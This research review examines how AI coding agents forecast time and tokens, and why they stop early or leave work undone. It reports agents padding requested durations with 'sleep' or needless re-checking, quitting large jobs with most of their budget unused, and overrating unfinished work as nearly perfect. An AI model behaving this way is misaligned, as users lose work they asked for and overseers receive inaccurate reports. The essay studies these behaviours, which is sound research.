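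These errors are far smaller than those in developers' stories. The essay *coding agents sense of time* puts the overestimate at ten to a thousand times and calls the habit "anthropocentric time bias". In its example, Claude Code plans three to four weeks for work it finishes in eleven minutes, an estimate 650 to 870 times too long at 40 working hours a week. Fable 5.1, working in the same harness, overestimated by an average factor of only 1.3 when it had to state its own time in minutes.

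Part of the gap must come from selection, because people write about the most absurd estimates. But the requests also differ, because a request for a plan leaves open who will do the work, and plans usually assume a human team. It also invites an answer in days or weeks, and even professionals give longer estimates when they estimate in days. So an agent could write "three weeks" in a plan and still answer "15 minutes" when asked about its own run. The plan would then be poor evidence of how long the agent expects to take. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of request on the same tasks.

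### The same guess for similar tasks

The slopes near 1 depend partly on how varied the tasks were. In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gets a working program and its documentation and must write its own version from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a forecast as their first line of output before starting the task.

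Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict around an hour and a half, whichever program they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8's runs lasted 10 to 177 minutes and averaged 85, so its guess was nearly right on average. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so a similar guess was about four times too long. The slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, close to agent B's.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
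| Mean run time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |

Newer models may forecast better, but the slope across a mixed set of tasks could be near 1 even if a model's guesses barely vary within each kind of task. A multiple-choice question obviously needs less time than a research project, whereas rebuilding one program looks much like rebuilding another. The results on pairs of tasks fit this explanation, since Garikaparthi's models ranked random pairs almost perfectly and hard pairs about as well as chance.

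In a follow-up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the agents either the task description alone, the description and the documentation, or both plus a chance to try the program. More information did not consistently make either model's forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol's longer. This differs from the usual account of the planning fallacy, in which people who focus on the details of a task forecast too little time.

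The guess of an hour and a half didn't match the time GPT-5.5 took, and it was also too short for a person, who could need hours or days to rebuild one of these programs.

### Whose time the question asks about

The most direct way to test whether agents quote human durations is to ask how long the same task would take different workers. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this in a preliminary study of 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each session, they asked the model how long a task would take one of three workers: "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models answered from the text alone, without attempting the task.

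Trivial changes in wording can shift models' answers, so the researchers also measured how much they changed the estimates. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. Changing the worker had a far larger effect. Fable's estimates for a human professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for other frontier AI agents.

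This result rules out plain copying of human durations as a general explanation. A model that only repeated how long people take would give the same answer for itself and for a professional, apart from the small changes that any rewording causes. Fable and Sol gave clearly different answers, even though each question named only one worker and so didn't prompt them to compare themselves with people.

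Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but both expected to be about ten times as fast on long ones. The main exception was tasks from OSWorld, in which the agent operates a computer desktop. Both models expected people to be faster at those.

The most extreme example was a request to rebuild LuaJIT, a program that runs code written in the language Lua. Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human. Sol estimated 240 and 250,000. The human estimates are around 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The models' estimates for themselves are eight hours and four hours, exactly one working day and half a working day. This may be a coincidence, since both are also round numbers of hours, but a model that estimated in human working days would give answers like these.

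The results leave open a less direct kind of inheritance, in which the model starts from a human duration and doesn't shorten it enough. Sol's estimates for people were three times as long as those for itself, and in the main study its forecasts for itself were about three times its real run times, so its estimates for people were roughly nine times its real run times. If those estimates were right, Sol divided the human duration by three when it should have divided by about nine.

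The figure of nine is only an illustration. It combines two studies with different sets of tasks, the models in one study had no tools, and nobody timed people doing the work. But it shows how a model could correctly predict that it will be faster than a person and still overestimate its own time by a large factor.

The lack of an advantage on short tasks also fits this account. If models apply no discount to small jobs, their forecasts for those jobs should be the most inflated. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did find, in an earlier comparison of Fable 5's and Sol's forecasts with their run times, that forecasts were more accurate for longer tasks. Plain copying therefore remains possible for small jobs, although the study rules it out as a general explanation.

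Three other explanations would account for similar numbers without a human starting point. The first is that models may have learned a separate, outdated figure for AI from articles and forum posts, which often report how long an agent took and in many cases describe older, slower systems. This would also explain why Fable and Sol gave similar answers for "you" and for "a frontier AI agent".

When asked about human professionals, the models may also have estimated a different job. They occasionally named the person who originally did the work. Two years may be a fair estimate for inventing LuaJIT, but the task was to rebuild a program that already existed. If the models sometimes estimated the original project, part of the difference between their estimates for humans and for AI reflects a larger job rather than a slower worker.

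The third possibility is that models estimate how long each step of a task will take and add up the times. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to explain their own estimates, the models listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. An agent that listed the right steps but allowed too long for each would overestimate the total. The time it allowed for each step could come from people, from older AI systems or from a wrong idea of how fast it produces text. However, a one-sentence reason is weak evidence of how a model arrived at a number, so the lists do not show that the models added up times for each step.

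When someone asks agents how long a job will take them, they estimate much less time than a human would need for big jobs, but no less for small ones. The claim that agents estimate their own work at human rates is therefore too simple, though they may still start from human durations.

### Forecasts in tokens

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a job will take, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they overestimated the amount of work in it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict the resources they would still need to finish a task. Three of the four sets of tasks had budgets in tokens: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; searches for answers to questions; and SWE-bench, a set of faults users reported in real software. The fourth was a simulated supply business with limits on time,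 money and storage space.

The researchers recorded a full run and then showed the same model the run up to a certain turn, along with its total budget and how much it had spent so far. The model had to predict a range for the remaining cost, or answer "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within the budget. In all 20 combinations of model and task set, the ranges were too low more often than too high.

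The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. An agent that relied on these judgements would carry on with hopeless tasks rather than give up early on tasks it could finish.

Lin and colleagues' results seem to contradict Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's finding that agents overestimate how long they will take. One difference is that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for forecasts before the work began. But in a pilot study, Lin and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their total token use before the first move in Sokoban and the search tasks, and the estimates were again too low more often than too high.

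A larger study of software tasks had a similar result. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents based on eight models could predict their token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks before starting. Each agent could look through the code and run commands before it answered. All eight models systematically underestimated, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Asking agents for a forecast before they start is therefore not enough to make them overestimate.

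The format of the answers doesn't explain the contrast either. In the main experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model that expected to exceed the budget had to answer "impossible". This removed some high estimates from the comparison and could have made the rest look too low. But in the pilot study and the study by Bai and colleagues, models answered with plain numbers and showed the same bias.

The tasks also differ, and a box-pushing puzzle that takes 2,500 tokens has little in common with reproducing a research paper. But SWE-bench is ordinary software work, much like many of the 222 tasks on which forecasts in minutes were mostly too high. The most likely explanation is therefore that agents tend to guess too high in minutes and too low in tokens.

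Token use is easy to underestimate because a harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on up to 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2.55 million. Bai and colleagues found that the models underestimated the amount of text they read by an especially wide margin. Repetition doesn't fully explain the bias, though, because the models also underestimated how much they wrote, and Lin and colleagues found the same bias when counting only new tokens.

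The same agent could easily underestimate how much work a job needs and overestimate how long it will take. Excluding time spent waiting for tools, an agent's run time is the number of tokens it writes divided by its speed. Suppose it expects to write 10,000 tokens in 15 minutes but writes 20,000 in five. It forecast half the true number of tokens and three times the true run time. Its forecasts imply a speed of about 670 tokens a minute, when the real speed was 4,000. This agent would be too optimistic about the amount of work, as people often are, and far too pessimistic about its speed.

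This pattern is consistent with agents basing their forecasts in minutes on human durations. People have written a great deal about how long work takes but almost nothing about how many tokens it takes, so a model has human figures to borrow only for minutes. However, a false belief about speed from some other source would produce the same pattern. The simulated business doesn't help decide between these explanations, because its weeks and dollars measured what the company used, not the model's own effort.

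The comparison is also limited because none of these studies had the same agent forecast both minutes and tokens for the same task. In addition, Lin and colleagues ran their models with little or no reasoning, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used the maximum.

Even a perfect estimate of human effort would be a poor guide to how many tokens an agent needs for a task. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long SWE-bench tasks would take a professional developer with the number of tokens agents used, and found only a modest rank correlation (0.32). Of the tasks that experts expected to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task expected to take under 15 minutes.

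An agent that estimated its token use by dividing every human duration by the same number would therefore be wrong about many individual tasks, even if the number were right on average. But because human time and token use are only loosely related, researchers studying early stopping can pick jobs that take a person a long time but need few tokens, or the reverse, to separate the effect of effort norms from that of the context limit.

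## Experiments that set a time and watch when agents stop

An agent's forecast shows how long it expects a job to take, but not whether it will stop before finishing. To test whether agents treat some amount of work as enough for one session, experimenters have to ask for more than fits in a normal sitting. If agents have such a limit, they should complete short requests but stop early on long ones, at a similar point whatever the task.

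### Requests for a set working time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran the largest experiment of this kind, with the same three agents and 222 tasks as in their main forecasting study. Each agent did each task three times, each time in a fresh session and with a different requested duration. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. For a given task, each was typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The prompt ended with an instruction to work for the "full" duration and complete the task as well as possible in that time.

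The agents could check a clock, but nothing enforced the requested time. An agent that returned early wasn't told to continue, and one that ran over could keep working until a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for that task. Fable 5.1 refused the task seven times, leaving 1,991 runs.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Within-task slope | Increase in run time when the request is 16 times longer |
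|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 0.90 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 0.24 | 1.9 times |

The slope measures how strongly an agent's run time responds to the requested time. If the requested time for a task grows by a factor of *k*, the run time typically grows by a factor of *k*^*β*, where *β* is the slope. Fable's slope is 0.24, so when the requested time is 16 times longer, its run time is typically about 1.9 times longer (16^0.24). The researchers compared runs of the same task because harder tasks had longer requested times and take longer anyway.

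On one job from TUA-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that use a command line, the agents responded differently to requests to work for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Astra worked for 1.6, 6.1 and 20.5 minutes, and Sol for 7.1, 6.3 and 21.5. Fable worked for 21.5, 21.0 and 22.2 minutes, so the request made almost no difference to how long it worked.

Fable returned early from 89% of the longest requests, after a median of 0.3 times the requested duration. This is weak evidence of a limit on how much work fits in one sitting, because Fable also overran 79% of the shortest requests and its early returns came at different times on different tasks. It answered one science question 32 seconds into a 20-minute request. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the user asks for.

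The exception is open-ended work, where an agent can always find more to build or improve. On five benchmarks of this kind, Fable's slope was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other 13. If the requested time were 16 times longer, Fable would therefore work about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks and 1.6 times longer on the rest.

One of the five is ALE-Bench, which consists of optimisation problems from programming contests. When asked to work on one problem for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61. It stopped after 30% to 41% of the requested time, so a fixed time limit would not explain the results. The pattern would fit an agent that overestimates how much time has passed, although Fable could check the clock and this is only one task.

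These results are evidence against a short, fixed limit on how long agents work in one sitting. They barely test for a limit as long as a working day, because only four tasks had requests for more than 8.3 hours of work. The instruction may also override a limit that would otherwise apply, because a request to work for a full hour gives the agent a reason to continue that most requests lack.

### The model matters more than the harness

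Fable ran in Claude Code, while Sol and Astra ran in Codex, so the harness could have caused part of the difference. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes.

| Within-task slope | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the harness moved each slope by about 0.15, while the gap between the models was about 0.7 in both harnesses. The model is therefore the main reason Fable ignores the requested time. Sol and Astra also differed considerably in the same harness.

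The harness did affect how long Fable worked. Its runs in Codex took a median of 1.7 times as long as its runs of the same tasks in Claude Code. It answered 43 of 54 questions correctly in Codex and 48 in Claude Code. In three of the Codex runs, it was still editing a slide presentation when it reached a 50-minute cutoff, and in one of those it had been asked to work for only six minutes.

In the transcripts, Fable tended to do most of its thinking before it first looked at the clock and then count the requested time from there, which may be one reason it overran short requests. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A norm about how much work is enough would not produce this mistake about when the period began.

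### What stopping early cost

Stopping early matters only if the agent could have used the remaining time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' scores on each task at the longest and shortest requested times, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Depending on the agent, 62% to 64% of tasks got the same score at both times, and only 23% to 25% scored higher at the longest.

Fable's scores are a weak test of what extra work can achieve, because Fable worked only about twice as long on the longer requests. Astra's scores are a better test, because it worked about 12 times as long. Astra improved on only 23% of tasks and did worse on about 13%. Each agent did each task only once per request, so chance may explain some of the declines, and if it does, it probably explains some of the improvements too.

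Many tasks also left little room for improvement. About a quarter were closed questions marked right or wrong, so an agent that answers correctly in one minute cannot score higher by working for 20. Stopping early on such a question is sensible, even if it breaks the instruction.

On some tasks, more time made a large difference. Fable scored 36% on one OSWorld task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Because the low score came from the shorter request, this single pair of runs shows that extra time helped on the task, not that Fable gave up too soon on a long request.

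Agents may also use less time than they have when the harness enforces the limit. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents wrote software tests under limits of 60 to 600 seconds. Many more tests ran successfully under the longer limits, so the agents needed more than a minute. But token use grew much less than the limit did, partly because agents could finish before time was up.

### Waiting and re-checking

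An agent can also meet a requested duration without doing more of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs on tasks that required tools. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was running then. Only 11 of Astra's 49 runs met this standard. In 24, Astra was re-checking earlier work, and in the other 14 it had apparently finished and then used a "sleep" command to wait until the time was up.

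Sol slept in three of 13 such runs. All four of Fable's runs counted as working, but Fable also filled time on closed questions. It had the answer to one science question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

Sleeping shows that an agent can keep a session open without finding more to do. The agents slept after they appeared to have finished, so the simplest interpretation is that they considered the task complete. An agent that thought it had done enough for one sitting might also wait, but it should then mention work left for later in its transcript. Re-checking is harder to judge because it can find real mistakes.

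Agents also re-check their work when nobody has asked them to fill a period of time. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step as agents tried to fix bugs, then tested each version to find when the fix first became correct. In the main experiments, which used two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after that point. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then took ten more steps.

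The agents spent most of these extra steps running tests and reading code. Some checking was reasonable because they couldn't see the official tests, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

These agents spend many steps on checking, which suggests that training did not teach them to cut every job short. The results are weaker evidence against a limit on how much work fits in one sitting, because one bug fix is a small job that would probably fit within the limit.

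### Runs that stop at about the same time

The closest match to a fixed sitting comes from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from scratch. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the agents no time limit or requested duration in their preliminary studies. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. GPT-5.5 had earlier shown a similar pattern, though its runs averaged about 17 minutes and ranged from five to 38. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes.

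The shorter runs left work undone. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 60.5% of the hidden tests for the rebuilt programs. In the later study, Sol scored 82.0% and Opus 5 scored 96.8%. An agent that stops after half an hour on both easy and hard programs, even though parts of them still don't work, behaves much as we would expect if it had a limit on how long it works in one sitting.

If the limit came from human habits, agents that had learned from similar human writing should stop at similar points, but Opus 5 worked about three times as long as Sol and five times as long as GPT-5.5. Sol and GPT-5.5 also differed from each other, although both are OpenAI models and ran in Codex. Opus 5's 93 minutes comes closest to the uninterrupted two-hour session that Parnin described for human programmers, but its run times varied more with the program than Sol's did, so its limit was less fixed.

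Models that share a norm might still have different run times if the norm applied to an amount of work, since one model may do the same amount faster than another. Later training could also have changed the norm in some models more than others. Allowing for these explanations makes the idea of a shared norm harder to test, because almost any set of run times would fit it.

GPT-5.5's forecasts don't explain when it stopped either. It expected to need 72 minutes on average and stopped after about a quarter of that time.

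A false belief that the task is done may explain Sol's behaviour better. When the researchers asked agents to score their own finished work, Sol consistently rated itself too highly, and on several runs gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50%. Opus 5 usually rated itself more than ten points too low, and it worked far longer. An agent that thinks its program is nearly perfect has less reason to keep testing it than one that doubts its work.

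This comparison involves only two models, and Opus 5 did not always underestimate its score. On the source code of the programming language PHP, both models guessed they had scored around 70%, but they actually scored 7% and 14.5%. The researchers also asked for the ratings after the runs ended, so we don't know what the agents believed when they stopped.

Users can override Sol's 30-minute default. In the main experiment, Sol finished within 5% of the requested time on 64% of the longest requests. For example, it worked for 81 minutes on a computer-aided design task when asked for 80.

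### Limits in minutes, turns and actions

A deadline can make an agent stop too early only if the agent takes account of the time it has left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether agents do this by having pairs of them negotiate a job offer. The agents had four to six minutes to agree but no clock, and each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute.

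Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model then used in ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the deadline only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the remaining time. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but agents that saw the remaining time were much more likely to accept one.

The same model did far better when the limit was a number of turns, reaching a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations with limits of five to nine messages. Under the deadlines, the agents that knew only the total time had exchanged an average of 6.7 messages, so most had enough turns to agree. A turn limit is easier in other ways, since a long message uses up no more of it than a short one, but the result shows that the agents could negotiate within a limit they could count.

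Showing the exact time was not the only way to help. A repeated reminder that the deadline was approaching, without any number, led to even more deals for GPT-5.1-chat-latest than the countdown did. In a later experiment, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. This worked very differently from model to model:

| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | Deadline stated once | Agent tracks time itself | Remaining time shown |
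|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

These agents failed by letting the time run out rather than by stopping too early, which makes it less likely that an unstated estimate of the remaining minutes decides when an agent stops. But the models are no longer current, and the negotiations lasted only minutes. Astra's results show that a newer agent with a clock can follow a time request closely.

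Models can also do less when the user mentions being short of time. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without a remark such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The remark shortened answers by an average of 5.5% to 10.6%, depending on the set of questions, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The remark may simply have worked as a request to be brief.

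Wang and colleagues also built a game in which the model moves across a grid to find a bomb before it explodes. Reasoning uses up time (for example, 500 tokens take five seconds off the clock), and the game shows the time left before each move. Two of the four models wrote less as time ran down, but their reasoning stayed about the same length in a version without a deadline. A model that underestimated the time left might therefore also do less work. However, reaching the same answer in fewer words is very different from leaving a feature half built.

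Agents may use all of a stated limit when they can count their actions against it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When the prompt stated a budget of eight actions, three small models mostly answered on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models answered on the sixteenth instead and got no more answers right. A model with its own fixed limit on searching would have stopped at the same point under both budgets, although even 16 searches may be too few to reach such a limit.

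This experiment also showed that agents may not act on what they appear to believe. The agents whose judgements the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it then chose to answer only one of those questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

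Zhang and colleagues also asked the three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Even when its own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B did so only about 5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B about 11%. Larger agents may follow their estimates more closely, and Claude Sonnet 5 did stop partly because of the evidence. Still, the small models' results suggest that an agent that says "two weeks" may not act on that figure.

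### The missing causal test

No published study appears to have changed an agent's estimate of the effort a job needs and then measured whether it defers more of the work. The experiments with requested durations and deadlines change the time available, not the agent's estimate of the effort. To test whether that estimate affects deferral, researchers would have to raise or lower it while keeping the job, the instructions and the available time the same.

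In a related experiment, reported in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) changed what models read about the value of effort. They gave various tasks to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one condition, a sentence before the task said that it was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard." The models then wrote shorter answers, and another language model rated their effort and performance lower. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided the one with this warning.

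This shows that a statement about effort can make a model do less. But the sentence is close to an instruction not to try, and it describes the work as pointless, not long. A person might gladly spend two weeks on a useful project but refuse to spend ten minutes on a useless one. The models also gave single answers, so they could not leave the rest for a later session.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that a model's plans can affect when it stops. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, they studied open models that reason in writing before answering mathematics problems. A linear formula could predict how many tokens of reasoning a model would write from its internal activity just before it began, with correlations above 0.8.

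The researchers then changed a model's internal activity by adding or subtracting a fraction of the average difference between its activity on hard and easy problems. Subtracting made the model reason for less time and usually get fewer answers right, while adding made it reason for longer. The change worked at least partly by altering how likely the model was to produce the marker that ends its reasoning.

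These models therefore seem to set a rough length in advance, and that plan helps determine when they stop. An agent could have a similar plan for a whole session. But the plan that Sheng and colleagues found tracked the difficulty of mathematics problems, and they did not test whether it reflects how long a person would take. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and used no tools.

Existing data could provide a first step towards the missing test. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have both forecasts and runs with a requested duration from the same agents on the same tasks. These could show whether Fable stops earliest, relative to its usual run time, on the jobs it expects to take longest. Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because jobs that an agent expects to take long also tend to be harder and to fill more of its context window.

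## Benchmark runs in which agents leave work undone

Benchmarks of long tasks show what agents do when nobody tells them how long to work. Researchers give an agent a job and a limit on resources, then record how much of the job is undone and how much of the resources is unused when it stops. An agent that leaves most of the job undone with most of its resources unused did not stop because they ran out.

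Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, collected detailed evidence of this kind by running five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks.

### How SkillHorizon lengthens a job

Each job consists of linked pieces of business work. In DocOps, one of seven simulated businesses, the agent publishes planning documents. For each page, the agent looks up the current versions of the pages that page depends on, runs a script to calculate the contents, sends the result for review, publishes it and updates a tracker. The researchers lengthen the job by adding pages that depend on earlier ones. The shortest jobs have six to ten pages and the longest have 52 to 105, but the procedure for each page stays much the same.

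Before any model attempts a task, a program that follows fixed rules completes it with the same tools, which proves the task is possible. The researchers sort tasks into five bands by the total number of tokens in the program's tool calls and the replies. The shortest band goes up to about 64,000 tokens and the longest up to about a million.

The program's run also determines how many tool calls the agent may make:

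*B* = *R* + *A*/2

Here *R* is the number of calls the program made, *A* is the number of those that carried out business operations, and *B* is the agent's allowance, rounded up. If the program made 1,200 calls and 1,000 of them were business operations, the agent gets 1,700 calls. Lookups and rejected attempts both count toward the allowance. The allowance is still fairly generous, because each model's successful runs typically used only 8% to 12% more calls than the program did. Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed by exhausting it.

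### Where the agents stopped

A local goal is a part of a task that the researchers can check separately, such as one page or one booking. All five models met a smaller share of these goals on the longest tasks than on the shortest.

| Model | Local goals met, shortest tasks | Local goals met, longest tasks | Whole tasks completed, shortest | Whole tasks completed, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
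| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |

Success rates can fall as jobs get longer even if an agent never gives up. If each step works 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. How much of its allowance an agent leaves unused is better evidence of whether it gave up.

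When Gemini submitted an unsuccessful final answer on the shortest tasks, it had typically met two thirds of the local goals and had 18.1% of its allowance left. On the longest tasks, it had met a median of 1.2% of the goals and had 96.1% of its allowance left. Those figures come from 188 of its 210 runs at that length. When GPT-5.6 Sol submitted an unsuccessful answer on the longest tasks, it had met a median of 17.1% of the goals and had 53.9% of its allowance left.

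Across all five models, at least 381 of the 1,050 runs on the longest tasks ended with an unsuccessful answer after the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half its allowance. Only five runs on the shortest tasks ended this way.

Agents sometimes leave work unfinished without giving up. On the longest tasks, they eventually corrected 74.1% of the goals that had failed a check, tried again without success on 15.8%, and never returned to the other 10.1%. On the shortest tasks, they corrected 88.7%. In another 656 runs, across all five task lengths, agents met at least three quarters of the local goals but not all. Completing that much of the work is quite different from stopping with 96% of the allowance left.

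### A fixed amount of work, or a job that looks too big?

If an agent had a fixed idea of how much work fits in one session, it should complete about the same number of items regardless of the job's size. LogisticsOps, in which agents arrange passengers' journeys and deliver their baggage, is a convenient test because its local goals are bookings. The average completion counts in this table follow from the published percentages and the range of job sizes.

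| Workload, up to | Bookings required | Gemini 3.8 Flash: share completed | Gemini 3.8 Flash: average number | GPT-5.6 Sol: share completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K tokens | 16 | 96.7% | 15 | 75.0% | 12 |
| 128K tokens | 32 | 88.5% | 28 | 60.6% | 19 |
| 256K tokens | 60–70 | 57.1% | 34–40 | 54.6% | 33–38 |
| 512K tokens | 120–144 | 2.0% | 2–3 | 38.1% | 46–55 |
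| 1M tokens | 224–320 | 0.4% | about 1 | 14.3% | 32–46 |

Gemini's results are inconsistent with a fixed limit on work per session. It fully completed 43.3% of the jobs with 60 to 70 bookings, so it could handle dozens in one session. When the jobs were twice as large, it finished only two or three bookings on average. We would expect this pattern if inflated time estimates led the agent to judge the whole job too big and give up near the start.

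These numbers could have other causes. Gemini's plan for a large job may go wrong immediately, or Gemini may work on all the bookings in parallel and have few complete when it stops. But working in parallel would use a lot of the allowance, and Gemini typically used very little of it on the longest tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average levels off between 30 and 55 bookings, which looks more like a quota. But in DocOps its average keeps rising with task length, from 5–8 pages on the shortest tasks to 21–43 on the longest. These averages could also come from a mix of runs that stop almost immediately and runs that continue much longer.

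Token and operation counts alone also don't explain where Gemini stops. In the longest band, it met 46.3% of the goals in FinanceOps, which involves processing accounts, and 0.4% in LogisticsOps. Both sets of tasks fall in the same token range. The FinanceOps tasks needed 2,221 to 5,092 business operations, and the LogisticsOps tasks needed 2,232 to 2,560.

The time a person would need might explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues measured workload in tokens, not human hours. The two businesses also differ in difficulty and in what counts as a completed goal. With an estimate of the human hours for each of the 1,050 tasks, researchers could use the existing runs to check whether, among tasks with similar token counts, agents stop earlier on those that would take a person longer.

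### One run that stopped after 11 pages

In one of the longest DocOps tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 required pages and then submitted a final answer. It had used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The harness returned a confirmation prompt with a warning that confirming would end the task and instructions for continuing. The agent confirmed without using another tool.

The agent had used about 16 attempts per page. At that rate, the other 70 pages would have needed about 1,100 attempts, and it had 1,543 left. Later pages can be harder because they depend on more of the earlier work, but the agent was not about to run out of attempts.

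The context window wasn't full either. The harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary when the input reaches about 200,000 tokens, and the input had not yet reached that length. The agent might still have stopped because it expected to run out of context later, a version of what developers call context anxiety.

The agent could probably have finished the work, since it had already carried out the procedure 11 times. Another model, Grok 4.6, completed every DocOps task at every length. Deference to the user is unlikely to explain why the agent stopped, because the harness had just given it the chance to continue.

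Several explanations remain. The agent may have wrongly believed it had finished, as the same model overrated its own work when it rebuilt programs in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study. Training may have taught it to avoid very long runs, or it may have learned to see 81 pages as too much for one session. The prompt could also have made stopping easier by allowing the agent to end the task "whether complete or incomplete", wording that few users would use.

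General training for brevity fits the wider pattern less well, because it should affect short jobs too. In the shortest band, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol had no measured failures in which they made little progress and left most of their allowance unused. Training that penalised only the total length of a run could still produce the pattern.

### The same model in another harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the FinanceOps tasks in Codex, again with medium reasoning effort. It completed 42 of them, compared with nine in the main harness. Unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to eight, and runs that exhausted the allowance fell from three to none.

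The researchers can't tell which change was responsible. The main harness gave the agent documents describing business procedures and required every response to be either a list of tool calls or a final answer. Codex let the model call the business tools directly. The two setups also managed context differently and accessed the model in different ways.

FinanceOps is also not where this agent left the most work undone. In the main harness, it met 86% to 94% of the local goals at every length, and it often failed because it did not meet the remaining requirements for the whole job, such as reviewing and publishing the accounts. The rerun therefore shows that a harness can greatly affect whether an agent finishes a nearly complete job. It is weaker evidence about an agent that stops after 11 pages of 81, for which a rerun of the DocOps tasks would have been more useful.

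This large effect is compatible with Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's finding that the model mattered more than the harness. They measured how closely agents followed a requested duration, and an agent's success rate could change while its response to such requests stayed the same.

### How to classify an unfinished run

An agent that stops with most of its allowance unused did not stop because it ran out, but it may have stopped for several other reasons, such as being unable to do the rest of the job. To tell these reasons apart, an analyst needs to know whether the agent was still making progress and what it wrote when it stopped. The analyst can also check by telling the agent to continue.

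| | Progress before the stop | Final message | If the user says "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Steady | Lists the rest as still to do | The agent makes further progress |
| False completion | Often steady | Reports the whole job as done | The agent finds nothing to do until someone points out the gap |
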